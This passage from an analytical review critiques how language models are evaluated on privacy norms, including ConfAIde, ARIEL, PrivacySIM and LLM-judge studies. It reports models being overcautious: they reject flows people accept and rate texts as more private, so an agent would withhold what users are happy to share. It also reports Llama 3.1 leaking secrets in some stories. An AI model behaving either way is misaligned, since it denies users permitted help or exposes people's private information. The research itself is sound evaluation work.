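The vignette labels seem fairly reliable. The new ratings correlated at 0.85 with the original study's, and if both sets are equally noisy, a perfect predictor would correlate at about 0.92 (the square root of 0.85) with either. If a model scored 0.6, noise would therefore explain little of its shortfall from 1.

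Other testers still use these labels. QCRI's *ConfAIDE* page describes a version with 196 items, twice the number of vignettes, that also scores models by correlation. Correlation doesn't measure how strict a model is overall, so a model could score perfectly and still refuse many information flows that people narrowly accept.

A good score on vignettes also doesn't guarantee that a model will protect private information. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) studied four small open models, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to tell appropriate from inappropriate flows using only a model's internal activations. The classifier scored up to 0.84 on ConfAIde's vignettes, which it had not seen in training, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet Llama 3.1 leaked the secret in 24 per cent of the 270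 third-tier stories.

Wang, Xiong and Shu call this a privacy awareness gap. The evidence for awareness is indirect, because a classifier can extract information from a model's activations that the model never uses when writing a reply. Even so, a leak by such a model does not show that it lacks the relevant information. None of the studies described here reports how a leading model from 2025 or 2026 scores on the 98 vignettes.

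### Predicting one respondent's answers

Flemings and colleagues scored models against individual answers, including those of 500 respondents to the voice-assistant survey. The table gives F1 scores for that survey in per cent, first for "appropriate" and then for "inappropriate".

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request only | 49.4 / 75.8 | 27.1 / 78.3 | 40.0 / 75.0 |
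| General norms from the survey | 59.1 / 71.5 | 58.4 / 71.1 | 57.7 / 73.6 |
| The person's 60 earlier answers | 81.8 / 91.0 | 79.0 / 90.6 | 81.4 / 91.0 |
| The earlier answers, through ARIEL | 87.2 / 94.2 | 87.4 / 94.2 | 86.6 / 93.8 |

When given only the request, Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude all score below what a constant answer would get on each label. Always answering "appropriate" scores 52.2 per cent on that label, and always answering "inappropriate" scores 78.6 per cent on the other. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because no single constant answer gets both scores. Converted to accuracy, the models' scores are about 67 per cent for Gemini and GPT-5 and 65 per cent for Claude, compared with 64.7 per cent for always answering "inappropriate".

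Most of this poor result comes from missing information. A model that sees only the request has to predict the same answer for every respondent, but respondents disagreed about many flows. Abdi and colleagues fitted logistic models to the survey answers, and even with a few facts about each respondent, these classified only about 73 per cent correctly. Anyone could use the public data to calculate the exact maximum accuracy for a model that sees only the request.

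Some of the disagreement with survey labels also comes from the models themselves. GPT-5's scores imply that it accepted about 11 per cent of the requests, while respondents accepted 35 per cent. But it accepted about 63 per cent of the flows on the education survey, where respondents accepted 46 per cent. A tester who used only one of these surveys would have concluded that GPT-5 is generally too cautious or generally too permissive, depending on the survey.

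Adding the survey's general norms to the prompt changed GPT-5's answers considerably, but its accuracy stayed at around 66 per cent. It now accepted about 47 per cent of the voice-assistant requests, which is surprising because most of the norms that Abdi and colleagues extracted are about unacceptable flows. Perhaps the model treated the list as complete and accepted any request that the list did not forbid.

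The person's own answers made much more difference, raising accuracy to 87–88 per cent on the voice-assistant survey and from 60–62 to 77–80 per cent on the education survey. Part of the gain may come from response styles and from near-copies of the test questions among the examples. The education survey probably contains fewer near-copies because it drew its questions at random instead of arranging them in grids, and this could explain its lower scores.

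### What ARIEL adds

ARIEL uses the user's earlier answers to requests that differ in only one detail to decide a new request, and leaves the decision to the user if those answers don't settle it. For example, if she gave a bank her full social security number to open an account, ARIEL approves a request for part of the number for the same purpose.

Flemings and colleagues report that ARIEL reduces the F1 error for "appropriate" by up to 40.6 per cent. That figure comes from the education survey, where GPT-5 scored 74.4 per cent with the earlier answers in an ordinary prompt and permission to abstain, and 84.8 per cent with ARIEL. The 10.4-point improvement is 40.6 per cent of the 25.6 points that separated the first score from 100 per cent.

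The two scores cover different requests. The ordinary prompt produced a decision on 2,961 of the 3,020 requests, while ARIEL decided only 1,603 and handed the rest back. Flemings and colleagues also report how an ordinary prompt without the option to abstain did on the requests that ARIEL decided. These are the F1 scores for "appropriate" on the education survey, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary prompt, may abstain | Ordinary prompt, ARIEL's requests only | ARIEL |
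|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.4 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 |

On the same 1,603 requests, GPT-5 scored 82.0 per cent without ARIEL, so ARIEL reduced error by about 16 per cent, not 40.6 per cent. The scores imply about 202 wrong decisions with ARIEL and 224 without it. Gemini's score rose more, by 5.4 points. On the voice-assistant survey, scores on shared requests rose by between 0.1 and 1.7 points.

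ARIEL is better at finding the requests that a model is likely to get wrong. On the voice-assistant survey, GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt was right about 92 per cent of the requests that ARIEL decided and 73 per cent of those that ARIEL referred to the user. The referred requests were 24 per cent of the total but accounted for half of GPT-5's errors. GPT-5 was poor at recognising these cases itself. When the prompt allowed it to abstain, it did so on only 79 of the 5,000 requests, and Gemma 3, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, abstained once.

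A simpler rule might do nearly as well as ARIEL, such as asking the user unless an earlier request differs from the current one in just one detail, but Flemings and colleagues do not report a comparison with one. ARIEL also has the advantage that a user can trace each decision to a particular earlier answer.

Gemma's improvement looks larger. Its F1 for "appropriate" on the voice-assistant survey was 62.5 per cent with an ordinary prompt and 75.5 per cent with ARIEL. But the comparison on shared requests covers only the three large models, so it is unknown how much of Gemma's 13-point gain comes from leaving out hard cases.

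ARIEL would probably decide fewer requests outside a survey, because real requests are likely to differ from each other in several details, while vignettes built from a template often differ in one. With 20 earlier answers instead of 60, ARIEL decided far fewer requests, but its F1 for "appropriate" fell by only 3.4 points, compared with 8.8 for the ordinary prompt.

Flemings and colleagues examined 20 of ARIEL's remaining errors. In 10, the language model had ranked the levels wrongly for that user, often because it had too little information about a recipient such as "housemates", who appeared only once or twice in the examples. The model itself was at fault in another 5, where it placed a detail at the wrong level of the ranking. The last 5 came from respondents' contradictory answers.

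### Simulating a person from a description

PrivacySIM, which Flemings and Annavaram assembled from five studies, gives the model a description of a respondent and asks it to answer the questionnaire as that person would. The description can include demographics, previous experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy, but not earlier privacy decisions. The test has 200 respondents from each study and 9,400 answers in all.

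The best of nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4 per cent of the answers when given a description of the person's experience and attitudes, and 36.3 per cent without one. Random guessing would average about 23 per cent, because most of the questions have four or five options and a guess on the chatbot survey's slider counts as a match if it is within 15 points of the answer.

An appendix has a more demanding comparison. For each question, Flemings and Annavaram predicted that everyone would give the most common answer (figures in per cent):

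| Study | Most common answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for AI agents | 54.0 | 42.7 |
| Chatbots in group chats | 37.4 | 36.4 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 55.6 | 41.8 |
| Sharing data with chatbots | 54.5 | 51.8 |
| Health consultations | 42.5 | 29.3 |
| Average | 48.8 | 40.4 |

In every study, a baseline that predicts the most common answer matches the survey labels better than the language model does, even though it uses no information about the individual. Flemings and Annavaram warn that the comparison is uneven, because the baseline uses the survey's answers, including those of the people it is tested on, while the model had access to none of them.

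That matters most for Tran and colleagues' survey about ChatGPT conversations, where about four in ten ratings are of a vignette nobody else saw. If the baseline groups answers by exact vignette, the "most common answer" in those cases is the respondent's own, so it is automatically correct. The baseline's score of 55.6 per cent is lower than this would suggest, so it may have grouped answers differently. Excluding this survey reduces the baseline's average lead from 8 points to 7.

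A model that correctly predicted how these groups usually answer could therefore have closed the gap between 40.4 and 48.8 per cent without any description of individuals, so the gap is mostly not due to missing information about them. Leaving aside the ChatGPT survey, the gap is widest for health consultations, where Chinese users judged who may see the mental-health or medical information they had told a chatbot. The model may have learned less about what is normal in that setting, or it may have wrongly predicted how strict people would be.

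The scoring rule may also penalise realistic answers. Suppose respondents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent between three options. A model that always chooses the first option scores 50 per cent, but one that reproduces the split perfectly, without knowing who gave which answer, scores only 38 per cent (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A model that follows the prompt and answers realistically as a specific person could therefore score below one that always chooses the most common answer.

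A model would need information about the person to score above 48.8 per cent, and the descriptions seem to contain little that is useful. Larger models did hardly any better with them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 40.3 per cent, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Qwen3.5 scored 37.3 per cent with 122 billion parameters and 37.0 per cent with 27 billion. GPT-5.4 gained half a point when it reasoned more. If the descriptions held useful information that the models were missing, stronger models should have used more of it.

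Noise in the labels also limits how well a model can score, but the amount of noise is unknown because the test has no repeated answers. If a respondent wavers between "somewhat acceptable" and "completely acceptable" on a five-point scale, matching their exact answer is a matter of luck.

Flemings and Annavaram offer another explanation for the low scores. Models often scored lower when given only people's attitudes than when given only their experience, which Flemings and Annavaram attribute to the privacy paradox. Their data can't establish this, because the "behaviour" that the models had to predict is also a set of questionnaire answers. The differences are also small, and experience did not always produce the higher score. Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.3 per cent with experience and 38.6 with attitudes, but Gemma 4 scored 37.8 with experience and 38.0 with attitudes. In the group-chat study,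 the "attitudes" are beliefs about which messages a chatbot can read, which reveal little about how much a person minds it reading them.

They also misdescribe one source of labels, saying that ratings in the ChatGPT survey varied sharply with the recipient and the purpose. Tran and colleagues detected no effect of either. A model that rated sharing people's conversations with hospitals as more acceptable than sharing them with technology companies would be following contextual integrity, but it could lose points against these labels.

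### When models agree and people do not

Researchers often use one language model to judge whether another has protected someone's privacy. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), who did not run the permission survey, tested this practice in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*. GPT-5 wrote replies, such as an email answering a friend's question, for 90 PrivacyLens scenarios. Ninety-four Americans, at least five per scenario, rated how helpful the replies were and how well they respected privacy. Five models answered the same questions, five times each.

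Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. People scored 0.36 and the five models together scored 0.78. The models' score includes agreement between repeated runs of the same model, which is more like asking one person five times than asking five people. Runs of the same model agreed with each other at 0.88 to 0.98. Without those same-model pairs, agreement between different models would be roughly 0.74, still about twice the human score.

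Agreement does not make the models right. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues also calculated how closely each model's ratings followed the average human rating on the privacy questions:

| Model | Rank correlation with people's average |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.27 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.07 |

The paper's text gives a correlation range of 0.24 to 0.68, which leaves out Mistral's result. GPT-5's ratings correlated most strongly with people's, but GPT-5 had also written the replies being rated, which could have biased its ratings.

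Noisy labels lower all of these correlations, because an average of five people is not very stable. If alpha approximates the reliability of one person's rating, then for an average of n people:

reliability = n × alpha ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × alpha)

With an alpha of 0.36, the average of five people's answers has a reliability of 0.74. Even a perfect predictor of public opinion would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.86 (the square root of 0.74) with the recorded averages. GPT-5's 0.68 should be compared with 0.86 rather than 1, while Mistral's 0.07 is too low for noise in the answers to explain. The 0.86 is a rough estimate, because the alpha covers the questions about helpfulness as well as those about privacy.

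Only some mismatches between models and survey labels are clear model failures. In one scenario, a character named Emily asked John for job-hunting tips, and the reply described another friend's upcoming interview. Four of the five people noticed that it did not answer her, but every model rated it as helpful in every run. In another, all five people considered credit card details sensitive, while Mistral found no financial data. Both are model failures. In a third scenario, a message to a childcare network included the children's names. Three people objected and two did not, so a model that disagrees with the majority there has made no obvious mistake.

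Wu, Kaushik and colleagues conclude that models used as judges should reflect the range of human opinion instead of giving a single score. Their prompt gave the models little chance to do so, since it contained "Imagine you are" followed by a character's name and no information about different raters. The narrow range of answers may therefore be due as much to the prompt as to the models.

### Rating how private a text is

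In a larger study, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) found that models can closely match average opinion on how private a text is. They asked 677 people from 45 countries to rate texts on a scale from "harmless" to "extremely private". The 250 texts included emails, medical questions, reviews and posts about mental health. Each person rated 20 texts, and 13 models from 2024 and 2025 rated all 250.

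People again agreed only weakly, with an alpha of 0.39. The larger models agreed strongly with the average human rating but much less with individuals. Each text had about 55 raters, so by the formula above its average rating has a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for five raters. More reliable labels may partly explain why models did so much better here than in the study by Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, although the task was also simpler.

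The low agreement between people may be due more to the question than to careless raters. The question "How private is the following text?" does not specify who would read the text or why. For a post about depression, one person may picture a stranger reading it, while another may picture it being read on the support forum where the author published it.

Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that models may generally be more objective than people, because many pairs of models agreed more than the average pair of people did (0.54). That average is unreliable because each person rated only 2 of the 25 texts from each of ten collections, so two people had only about 1.6 texts in common, while two models had all 250. The three OpenAI models reached 0.98, perhaps because models from the same company share much of their design and probably their training data, so they could also share a bias.

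Some evidence suggests that the models share a bias toward rating texts as more private than people do. People most often chose the two lowest levels of the scale, while the models more often chose "somewhat private" or "very private". A tester who used the models' ratings to decide which texts need protection would protect more of them than most people consider necessary. That may be a sensible precaution before publishing a data set, but an agent with the same tendency would withhold information its user is happy to share.

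### Rewording the prompt

A model's score can also depend on how the tester phrases the question. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu tested GPT-4o mini and six versions of Tulu 2, an open model, on ConfAIde's 98 vignettes and on 6,912 vignettes based on the smart-home survey. They had ChatGPT reword the instructions in ten ways, and they put the answer options in three orders. They used 33 prompts per vignette for the Tulu 2 models and nine for GPT-4o mini.

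The models were set to give the same answer each time they received the same prompt, so any variation had to come from the wording or the order of the answer options. Rewording changed the answers of every Tulu model considerably, and GPT-4o mini's much less. Reordering the options affected all seven models. A low score from a single prompt may therefore reflect an unlucky phrasing, and one model's small lead over another may disappear when the prompt is reworded. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent, but testers can only find out by varying the prompt.

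Shvartzshnaider and Duddu kept only the smart-home vignettes on which most of a model's answers agreed. This removes answers that depend on phrasing, but also the vignettes on which the model is least certain, so a score on the rest would be too high. A model that answers "somewhat unacceptable" to every vignette would also pass the filter.

For ConfAIde, they instead averaged each model's answers over all the prompts and subtracted the average human rating. The mean difference across the vignettes was closer to zero for two versions of Tulu than for the other models, which they interpret as better alignment with people's expectations. But errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a model that rates half of the flows a point too high and the other half a point too low has a mean difference of zero. Averaging the absolute differences would reveal these errors.

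Shvartzshnaider and Duddu treat the smart-home vignettes as having no ground truth and compare the models' answers with published findings instead. GPT-4o mini objected to advertising and indefinite storage, the two conditions that respondents rated lowest. Apthorpe and colleagues did collect ratings, but only for 3,840 flows, so at least 3,072 of the 6,912 vignettes describe flows that no respondent judged. A model's unusual answers about those flows can't be checked against human ratings.

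Where human ratings exist, they come from one wording and one layout. If a model's answers to ten paraphrases differ from the human average, this may be partly because people would also have answered the paraphrases differently. Asking a few hundred respondents to rate the same information flows under two or three of the paraphrases would show how much of the variation is specific to the models.
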